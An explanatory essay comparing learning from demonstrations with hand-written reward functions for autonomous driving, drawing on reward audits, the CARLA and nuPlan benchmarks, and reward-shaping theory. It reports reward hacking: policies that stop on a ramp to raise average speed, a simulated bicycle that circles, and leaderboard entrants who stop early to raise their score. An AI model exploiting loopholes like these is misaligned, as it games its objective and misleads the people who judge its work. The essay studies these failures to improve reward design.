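# Learning from Demonstrations versus Hand-Written Reward Functions in Vehicle and Robot Control

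## What do reward functions and demonstrations tell a machine?

Engineers have two main ways to specify a task for a machine that learns to control a vehicle or robot. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, a formula that scores each step of behavior, and the machine searches by trial and error for behavior that earns a high total. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task and the machine learns from the recording. Its practical advantage, according to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is that an expert can often show a behavior more easily or more safely than an engineer can write it down or a robot can discover it by experiment.

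One example illustrates most of the ideas involved. A car on a highway ramp must merge into traffic and leave at an exit about two kilometers later.

### Basic terms

The state is a description of the situation at one moment: the car's position and speed, the vehicles around it, how much ramp remains. An action is what the car does next, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the machine observes into an action or into a probability for each possible action. The reward $r_t$ is the number that the reward function gives to step $t$, and the return is the sum of those numbers over one drive. Most algorithms weight later rewards less, so the quantity that the learner maximizes is the expected discounted return:

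$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one possible drive of $T$ steps. The expectation averages over all the drives the policy might produce. These vary because other drivers are unpredictable and the policy may be partly random. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Engineers commonly pick a value close to 1.

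The choice of discount factor $\gamma$ can change what the car ought to do. Suppose the reward is +1 for reaching the exit, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the car acts ten times a second. It can wait at the end of the ramp forever, for a return of 0. Or it can merge, in which case it crashes after three seconds with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the exit after a minute. Merging has a higher expected return than waiting when $(1-p)\gamma^{600}$ exceeds $p\gamma^{30}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the car should merge only if the chance of a crash is below about 0.3%. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it should merge at any risk up to about 36%. An engineer who wrote this reward probably had neither threshold in mind.

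A demonstration is a recording of the states, and sometimes also the actions, of an expert doing the task. The expert is usually a person but can be an existing controller. Driving logs often hold only the states. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, had data on the cars' paths but not the drivers' steering and acceleration. It used a model of vehicle motion to calculate the actions that would have produced each path.

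One further quantity connects demonstrations to rewards. The occupancy measure is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with the usual discount on later visits. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Expected return is then a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. (Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Each valid occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy. Because expected return depends only on $\rho_\pi$ and $R$, a car whose occupancy measure equals the expert's will earn the same expected return as the expert under every reward function of this kind, including one that captures what the expert cares about but has never written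 down.

### What each source leaves out

A reward function assigns a number to any state and action, even for a car sideways across two lanes, so it can rank outcomes that no expert has ever shown. But anything missing from the formula has no effect on the reward. Under the reward above, a car that forces a truck to brake hard gets the same reward as one that slips into a wide gap. So does a car that drives down the shoulder to the exit. An engineer can add a penalty for driving on the shoulder, but that still leaves tailgating, speeding and lurching, and every new term has to be weighted against all the others. Gammelli and colleagues warn of reward hacking, in which a learner exploits the designer's mistakes to get high reward through behavior the designer did not want. Lu and colleagues add that a policy trained on reward alone may be technically safe but drive unnaturally, and may have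 trouble making progress where it has to coordinate with other drivers, as it does when merging.

A reward function also contains no method for earning the reward. In the example, the +1 arrives some 600 actions after the car leaves the ramp, and the learner has to work out which of those actions mattered. This is called the credit assignment problem. Designers often respond by adding shaping reward, such as a small bonus for matching the speed of traffic. Shaping reward is meant to guide learning rather than measure the outcome the designer wants, and it introduces further assumptions.

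Demonstrations include many details that nobody would think to list. A recording of a competent merge includes the size of the gap the driver accepted, the speed at which the car entered it, and perhaps a small adjustment that let the driver behind ease off. It doesn't include the driver's reasons. If the driver slowed halfway down the ramp, the recording doesn't show whether it was for a truck, for the bend, or out of habit. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a car crossing a city. A learner that works out what the expert prefers, such as faster roads with fewer stop signs, can choose a sensible route even at an intersection the expert never visited, where a learner that copies the expert's turns has nothing to go on.

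Working out an expert's preferences from demonstrations is hard because many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration.

Recordings also cover only the situations the expert encountered. A driver who merges well never ends up half on the shoulder with the ramp running out, so the recordings don't show how to recover from there. A policy that copies this driver may well end up there, because small copying errors carry it away from the expert's path. Good drivers also rarely crash, so their data contains few collisions. As Lu and colleagues put it, safety is only implicit in the demonstrations, whereas a reward can penalize a crash directly.

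### Families of methods

Lu and colleagues sort learning methods for driving by whether they use demonstrations, whether they use rewards, and whether they train in closed loop. In closed-loop training, the policy's actions affect its next input. In open-loop training, the policy only predicts actions, and its predictions don't change the recording. If we add learning from takeovers to their list, the same properties distinguish six families of methods.

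| Family | Written reward? | Demonstrations? | Closed-loop practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a written reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Behavior cloning | No | Yes | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | No, the method infers one | Yes | Usually, to optimize the inferred reward |
| Imitation without a task reward, such as adversarial imitation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from takeovers | No | Often some to begin with, then human corrections | Yes |
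| Mixtures of demonstrations and reward | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Behavior cloning, the simplest way to use recorded merges, is supervised learning. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation, typically by maximizing the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the merges and then trains a policy to maximize it. Adversarial imitation trains the policy until a classifier cannot distinguish its merges from the expert's. In learning from takeovers, a human supervises the car as it practices and takes control when, for instance, the car is about to run out of ramp. The learner then uses the correction, or just the fact that the human stepped in, as its training signal.

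These families overlap. Adversarial imitation uses a number to steer the policy, but that number comes from the classifier rather than a hand-written function. The families overlap even more in methods that combine recorded behavior with rewards or penalties. Lu and colleagues add penalties for nearing other vehicles or the road edge to an imitation objective and train in simulation. Offline reinforcement learning, which they list separately, learns from recorded behavior with rewards attached and does not try out actions during training.

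Two reinforcement learning algorithms appear often in this work. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for driving. PPO takes several gradient steps on each new batch of experience and clips the update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. The Waymo method is based on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains one network to estimate the return from each action and another to choose actions with high estimates, with a bonus for varied choices.

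### Two meanings of "reward-free"

In this subject, a reward-free method learns a task without a written task reward. Adversarial imitation and behavior cloning are both examples. The learner needs another source of information about the task, usually a person.

Theorists also use "reward-free" for a different problem. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies how a learner should explore when it will receive its reward function only afterwards. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) divides the process into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner acts for $K$ episodes and records states and actions but sees no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a set of reward functions and must compute a near-optimal policy for them from the recorded data, without acting again. The aim is to make $K$ as small as possible.

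*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) observes that engineers often handcraft the reward, find it hard to design, and end up training a new policy for each version. If the learner instead explored once without a reward, engineers could reuse what it learned for every version. A car could learn how traffic behaves on a ramp, and its designers could then ask for the quickest merge, or the smoothest, without sending it out again. But someone still has to write those rewards, so this kind of reward-free learning doesn't solve the specification problem. The learner also has to visit every significant pair of state and action many times. For a car, those pairs presumably include collisions, so the exploration would have to happen in a simulator.

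### What CARLA and nuPlan measure

Much of the evidence about learned driving comes from two test beds, and their scores are easy to misread.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, and used it to compare a conventional modular system with systems trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning. CARLA simulates cameras, radar and lidar, lets users control the weather, and runs the surrounding vehicles through a built-in traffic manager. The project is still active and released version 0.9.16 in September 2025. Its public leaderboard tests each entrant on a series of routes with staged traffic situations, such as lane merging.

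The main metric is the driving score. Each route's score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls with every infraction, and the final score is the average over routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a fixed factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead adds a coefficient for each infraction to a running sum $C$ and sets the penalty to $1/(1+C)$.

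| Infraction | Version 2.0: multiply by | Version 2.1: add to $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The organizers made the change in March 2025 because entrants had found that they could score higher by stopping partway. CARLA complained that the aim had become finding the best moment to stop. Under version 2.0, a car that hits another vehicle once in every quarter of its route has a score of 15, 18, 16 and 13 at the four quarter marks, so it does best to park at the halfway point. Under version 2.1 the figures are 15, 21, 24 and 26, so it does best to finish. But stopping early can still score higher under version 2.1. A car with a clean first half that expects two collisions in the second scores 50 by stopping halfway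 and only 42 by finishing. The driving score is a metric and not a training reward, but the entrants treated it much as a learner treats a reward and found a gap in its design.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Many published results, including those of Jaeger and colleagues, use the version 2.0 metric.

The other test bed, nuPlan, takes its opening scenes from 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. The original *NuPlan* (2021) paper set three tasks. The open-loop task compares the planned path with the human driver's, without using the plan to move the car. The plan does move the car in the two closed-loop tasks, which differ in how other road users behave.

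In the non-reactive task, the other road users replay their recorded movements. If the learned car merges a second earlier than the human did, the vehicle behind drives into it because it is following its recorded path. In the reactive task, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap ahead, so they brake for a car in front of them. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in both tasks.

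Both closed-loop scores are calculated the same way. Four checks act as multipliers: at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, failing to make progress and driving in the wrong direction. Outright failure on any of them sets the scenario's score to zero. They multiply a weighted average whose weights, like those in a reward function, were chosen by people, with 5 for keeping a safe time to collision, 5 for progress along the route, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort. An otherwise perfect merge that fails the comfort check because of harsh braking therefore scores 14/16, or 87.5 on the 100-point scale that most papers use.

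IDM traffic is also less responsive than the label "reactive" suggests. An IDM vehicle keeps to the center of its lane and responds only to what is directly ahead, so it will not make room for a car still on the ramp. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced these vehicles with ones controlled by a neural network trained on real traffic. They ran eight-second simulations of hard scenarios with the same planner driving the test car each time. The test car's collision rate with other vehicles was 2.33% in IDM traffic, 1.53% in replayed traffic and 1.45% in the learned traffic. The rule-based IDM vehicles collided less with one another, but they were the worst of the three at dealing with the test car. The reactive scores that Jaeger and colleagues reported earlier that year come from IDM traffic.

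## What assumptions do hand-written driving rewards contain?

The merging car's reward was simple, but its designer still assumed that only arrivals and collisions count, and that they count equally. A shaping bonus would have added the designer's guess about how good drivers merge.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked for decisions like these in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from 2017 to 2020. They studied ten of the papers closely enough to reconstruct the whole reward. They also wrote eight checks for errors that a designer can run before choosing a learning algorithm.

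| Check | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving rather than for an outcome? |
| 2. Preference order | When people agree that one drive is better than another, does it earn the higher return? |
| 3. Risk tolerance | How often could the car crash and still earn more than it would by staying parked? |
| 4. Loopholes | Do trained policies have a bad habit that earns them reward? |
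| 5. Missing terms | Which outcomes have no effect on the reward? |
| 6. Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Did someone adjust the reward until the policy looked good? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Did the authors publish the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive? |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on checks 1 to 4 as a flaw in the reward and a failure on checks 5 to 8 as a warning.

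### Which outcomes count

Knox and colleagues list outcomes that a driving reward might measure: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car. Omitting an outcome gives it a weight of zero. The merging car's reward, for example, omitted the passengers' comfort.

Adding terms to a reward can make it count the same harm twice. If a designer penalizes both collisions and repair bills, the car is penalized twice for denting its own fender. The designer can't delete either term, because only the collision penalty covers injuries to other people and only the repair-bill penalty covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs, then dropping the repairs that the repair-bill penalty already counts.

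Even a reward term that everyone would include, such as progress, can be hard to define. One simple measure is the share of the route that the car has completed. By that measure, a ride service that drops every passenger off halfway has the same 50% average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

### Whose interests count

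Passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in a drive. Knox and colleagues note that the right balance among them may differ between regions and even between trips. Designers rarely intend to ignore any of these people, but they can do so by accident when they choose what to measure.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), gives an example of a car merging onto a highway from a ramp. In their traffic simulator, a learning policy controls the merging car's acceleration, and IDM, the car-following formula described earlier, controls the surrounding traffic. The true objective was a short average commute with little acceleration, but they trained policies to maximize the average speed of all the cars, which sounds similar.

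When the reward was average speed, small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. Suppose, for illustration, that 19 cars are on the highway at 30 meters per second and one is on the ramp. If the merge slows everyone to 28, the average speed is 28. If the ramp car stops instead, the average is 19 × 30 / 20, or 28.5. Blocking the ramp therefore earns more reward, even though the people on it never reach their destinations.

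This is the kind of loophole that check 4 covers, and comparing 28.5 with 28 is close to the test that Knox and colleagues recommend. In the test, the designer takes a drive that contains the bad behavior, changes it as little as possible to remove that behavior, and calculates both returns. If the worse drive earns more, the reward contains a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed them and adjusted their rewards.

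Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks and sorted the flaws into three types. Some rewards gave the right outcomes the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity (such as speed instead of commute time), and some measured the right quantity over too small an area (such as speed only near the merge). Five of the nine led to policies that did badly on the true objective. In four of those five, performance fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. So a reward that works with a small network may fail with a larger one, and the failure may be hard to predict from results with smaller ones.

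These figures don't show how often real designers make such mistakes, since Pan and colleagues introduced the flaws deliberately. Of the 23 mean-speed policies they could clearly label, only 7 were problematic. The ramp has nevertheless become a standard test case. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill's *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) both use it.

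A designer can put the people on the ramp into the reward, but must then decide how much they count. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller that regulates how quickly cars enter a highway. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = 1.5\hat{v}_{m} + \hat{v}_{u} + 0.5\hat{v}_{d} - 2\hat{o}_{m} - \hat{o}_{u} - \hat{l}_{q} - 20C_{\text{spillback}}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is speed as a share of free-flow speed, and $\hat{o}$ is how densely cars occupy the road. The subscripts stand for the merge zone and the stretches upstream and downstream of it. $\hat{l}_q$ is the queue on the ramp as a share of the ramp's capacity, and $C_{\text{spillback}}$ rises once the queue passes 90% of capacity.

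Below that level, filling another 30% of the ramp lowers the reward by 0.3 points. If free-flow speed is 100 km/h, a 20 km/h increase in merge-zone speed offsets that loss. The queue term also counts cars, not how long each has waited, so it penalizes one driver stuck for twenty minutes as much as twenty drivers who wait a minute each. People would disagree about whether that is fair, so a designer who writes this formula is taking a position on the question.

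### Crashing or staying parked

The weights in a reward are hard to judge by eye. Suppose a car drives a 1 km route, earns 1 point per meter and loses 100 points for a crash, which ends the drive. The penalty is 100 times the reward for a meter, but a car that crashes halfway has earned 500 points and still finishes with 400, which is more than the 0 it would get for staying parked.

Knox and colleagues took the reward functions from the papers they had studied closely and compared the return for a parked car with the return for a drive that crashes halfway. They assumed that almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They left out one paper because its simulated cars apparently couldn't collide. Seven of the other nine rewards gave the drive that crashes a higher return.

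Some rewards penalize crashes very lightly compared with what they give for driving. CIRL, a 2018 method from Liang and colleagues, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. According to the audit, it also gives a car traveling at 60 km/h 60 points every tenth of a second, so the car makes up the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in less than 0.2 seconds of driving. The reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1 point per meter and subtracts 0.00002 points for destroying the car, on the 0-to-1 damage scale that Knox and colleagues describe.

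A reward can also wrongly rank crashing above staying still by penalizing a stationary car too heavily. Under a reward from Wang and colleagues (2020), a car that stays still loses about 3,700 points, mostly for failing to travel at the desired speed, while a car that crashes halfway gains about 175.

For these calculations, Knox and colleagues usually assumed a 1 km route when a paper didn't give the length, and they assumed that the car drove well until it crashed. They also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Omitting it probably matters little here, because when a reward function gives steady positive rewards during the drive and a penalty for the crash at the end, discounting shrinks the penalty by more than it shrinks the sum of the earlier rewards.

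### How many crashes are acceptable?

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. Check 3 asks how far above. No real drive is certain to succeed, so the designer looks for the success probability $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With the crash penalty raised to 600 on the same 1 km route, success earns 1,000, a crash halfway earns −100, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when $1000p = 100(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. This gives $p = 1/11$, or ten crashes for every successful trip.

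Knox and colleagues convert this to distance to compare it with human drivers. For each crash, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ full routes plus half of the route on which it crashes. With $p = 1/11$, that is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 km per crash.

In this example, the car earns 1,000 points per kilometer, so the crash penalty has to equal 1,000 times the number of kilometers the car should drive per crash.

| Crash penalty | Return from crashing halfway | Point at which driving and parking are equal |
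|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | None, because even a certain crash beats parking |
| 600 | −100 | 0.6 km per crash |
| 2 million | about −2 million | 2,000 km per crash |
| 100 million | about −100 million | 100,000 km per crash |

Under the two published rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash, driving and staying parked scored equally at 0.11 km and 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with crash rates for American drivers, including an estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager would score as well by driving as by staying parked, which implies roughly 2,000 km per crash for the teenager.

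The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rewards. One of the nine was for a racing game. The two best performers covered tasks of about 20 and 40 meters, at an intersection and in a crowd, where each meter is more dangerous than a meter of ordinary road. The human figures also count only crashes reported to the police. But I doubt that these differences come close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

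Even with a low break-even point, the trained car may crash less than once per kilometer, because crashes lower its return and it will avoid them when doing so gives up little other reward. The break-even point shows how much crashing the reward would allow if safer driving were hard to learn.

A penalty of 100 million points seems less absurd when converted to money. If a kilometer of travel, which earns 1,000 points, is worth \$1 to the passenger, the penalty is \$100,000 per crash. The original penalty of 100 points is only ten cents. Knox and colleagues suggest writing the whole reward in a currency so that all its terms share a unit. Some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at \$11.6 million in 2020.

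### Does a large penalty teach the car not to move?

In practice, a crash penalty of 100 million can keep a car from learning to drive. Early in training, the car crashes on most drives, so it receives the penalty nearly every time it sets off and no penalty when it stays still. It may therefore learn to stay parked, which gives it no driving practice.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think a lenient penalty solves the problem. A penalty small enough to keep a beginner moving is too small for a competent driver, so the designer would have to raise it as the car improved. But the reward is supposed to define the task, which doesn't change as the driver gets better. They would instead start from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or treat the leniency as temporary shaping. With shaping, the designer fixes the true penalty at a level that people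 would accept on real roads, starts training with a smaller penalty, and raises it in steps to the true value.

I find this a convincing account of where the leniency belongs, but Knox and colleagues didn't test whether the method works. They leave a demonstration to future research. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews rewards that change during training and lists as unresolved how the speed of change relates to the learner's stability.

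Rare crashes would also make learning noisy. At one crash per 100,000 km, a car practicing on a 1 km route would crash about once in 100,000 drives, and its estimate of the average return would jump after each crash.

### Hints about good driving

Raising the penalty gradually works only if the designer keeps the true reward separate from the shaping reward. Designers rarely did this in the papers that Knox and colleagues audited.

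A review of 19 papers confidently identified reward shaping in 13 and found that another 2 arguably used it. The shaping rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalized them for drifting from the center of the lane, changing lanes or turning the wheel. These rules of thumb are plausible but sometimes wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is weaving.

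A penalty for fuel use can also discourage a necessary action, because a car must sometimes accelerate to avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues consider this penalty legitimate because people do care about fuel. With the right weights, a car gives up some fuel economy to avoid a crash, and the overall result is better. Nobody cares about the center of the lane for its own sake, so a car that gives up something valuable to stay there makes the overall result worse.

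Eight of the ten papers in the close study used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two, a 2018 paper by Jaritz and colleagues on a racing game, also reported that the cars took slower lines through corners because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

The reward function in Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) contains a lot of driving knowledge. Its main term rewards the car for matching a desired speed, which the designers' code calculates from the traffic lights and obstacles ahead. The designers have therefore already built much of the decision about when to slow down into the reward, and Knox and colleagues remark that the result looks somewhat like supervised teaching.

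Shaping has caused unintended behavior in robotics for decades. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot whose designers add a reward for getting the ball. The robot can then collect more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

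### Shaping that preserves the best policy

One kind of shaping avoids these failures. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proposed giving every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the machine moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

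For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding closer then earns a bonus, and riding the same distance away brings an equal penalty. Without discounting, the bonuses and penalties over a full circle add up to zero.

The general argument uses the same cancellation. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The second step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$, discounted by $\gamma$, which makes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

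$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the other term goes to zero if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. If the task does end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

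Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, shows that shaping lowers the expected return of every action in state $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that this kind of shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes sure to preserve the best policy, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

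The condition on final states is easy to overlook, and it matters a great deal for driving. Go back to the 1 km route with a crash penalty of 100. Suppose that the designer really cares about arriving, which is worth 1,000 points, and added the point per meter only as encouragement. The potential is then the number of meters driven. A car that crashes halfway has collected 500 points of encouragement, but the crash ends the drive, so the potential falls to zero and the car has to give all 500 back. It finishes with −100, which is worse than parking. (A successful car gives back its 1,000 points of encouragement on arrival and keeps the 1,000 for arriving.)

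Potential-based shaping corrects the preference order but not the risk tolerance. Success still earns 1,000 and a crash −100, so the break-even point is still 0.6 km per crash. This kind of shaping preserves the best policy under whatever true reward the designer wrote, even if that reward's crash penalty is far too small.

The choice of potential still affects how quickly the machine learns. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew those returns would have little need for training, but a rough estimate can help. In the grid-world experiments Klassen presents, the estimate was based on the distance to the goal, and Ng and colleagues report that such potentials substantially reduce learning time.

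### Tuning and reporting

The remaining two checks concern how researchers design a reward and what they publish about it. Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until they were satisfied with the policy. A reward tuned to one algorithm and one length of training may not suit another.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive. These details can reverse what a reward encourages. Suppose a car loses 0.1 points at each step and 10 points for a crash, which ends the drive. A car stuck in a jam for 200 steps would lose 20 points by waiting, so it would score higher by crashing at once. If the drive continued after a crash, crashing would only lower its score.

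*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes that developers keep a document throughout a system's life that records the reward, each change to it and the reasons. Its example is a hypothetical system for smoothing stop-and-go traffic at a freeway exit, with a change log that includes complaints from the people affected. Outsiders could use such a record to see the reward's weights and object to them, though the weights could still be wrong.

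### Has practice improved?

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA. Their catalog of reward terms gives a rough picture of more recent practice:

| Reward term | Papers |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 72 |
| Speed control | 59 |
| Distance from the lane center or planned path | 38 |
| Alignment with the lane or next waypoint | 31 |
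| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Progress | 14 |
| Traffic violations, such as running a red light | 7 |
| Jerk, meaning rapid changes in acceleration or steering | 4 |

Shaping is still common. At least 46 papers reward the car for its position in the lane or its heading, and 23 of them reward both, which looks redundant because a car pointing the wrong way soon leaves the center of the lane. Delavari and colleagues classify both terms as safety, whereas Knox and colleagues would call lane-centering a hint about how to drive. Far fewer papers reward outcomes that passengers and other road users care about, such as a smooth ride and obedience to traffic lights.

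The survey is an imperfect test of whether the audit changed anything. Some of its papers predate the audit, and at least one, by Toromanoff and colleagues, appears in both. More importantly, its tables list the terms each paper used but not their sizes. Most designers penalize crashes, as most did before 2021, but the tables don't show whether the penalty for a crash now outweighs the reward for a few hundred meters of progress.

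## Can trial and error produce a sound reward?

Designers usually choose the terms and weights of a reward by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, change the reward and train again. In the merging example, the first reward might produce a car that waits at the end of the ramp. The designer adds a bonus for speed, and the next car forces its way into gaps that are too small. A larger collision penalty fixes this, and the designer stops once the merges look good.

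At that point the designer knows that one reward, combined with one learning algorithm and one set of traffic situations, produced acceptable behavior. The reward may still fail with another algorithm or on another ramp. It may even favor unwanted behavior that the policy hasn't discovered yet.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then ran experiments on a task small enough that they could work out which behavior any given reward favors.

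The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The reward is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A designer could match the goal exactly by giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

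Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and threw out the combinations that were plainly wrong, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained agents on every one and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another.

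One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger, compared with about 13,000 for agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99.

Nobody would write most of the 5,196 rewards, so the comparison could exaggerate the problem. But Booth and colleagues repeated it with 107 rewards written by experts and four different algorithms. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the other. The problem affects research as well as design, because a rival algorithm starts at a disadvantage if a team tests it on a reward tuned for the team's own algorithm.

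The expert rewards came from a study of 30 people, mostly graduate students, who had researched, used or taken an in-depth class on reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these people, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to do the task in at least one layout of the grid. The share of valid rewards was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random with each training run and people tried about four rewards on average, so some may never have seen their reward fail.

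Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. These were 15 of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Each of the 15 had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A discarded reward needed only four extra hunger-free steps per 200-step episode to count as better, so this is weaker evidence of a problem than the invalid rewards are.

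### Scoring steps instead of sums

Transcripts of the participants talking aloud as they worked suggest why so many rewards were invalid. Most people (83%) at some point ranked the four states by how good they seemed and assigned rewards in that order. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre state that the agent can stay in forever may be worth more than an excellent one that it has to leave. Only 30% of the experts mentioned anything of this kind.

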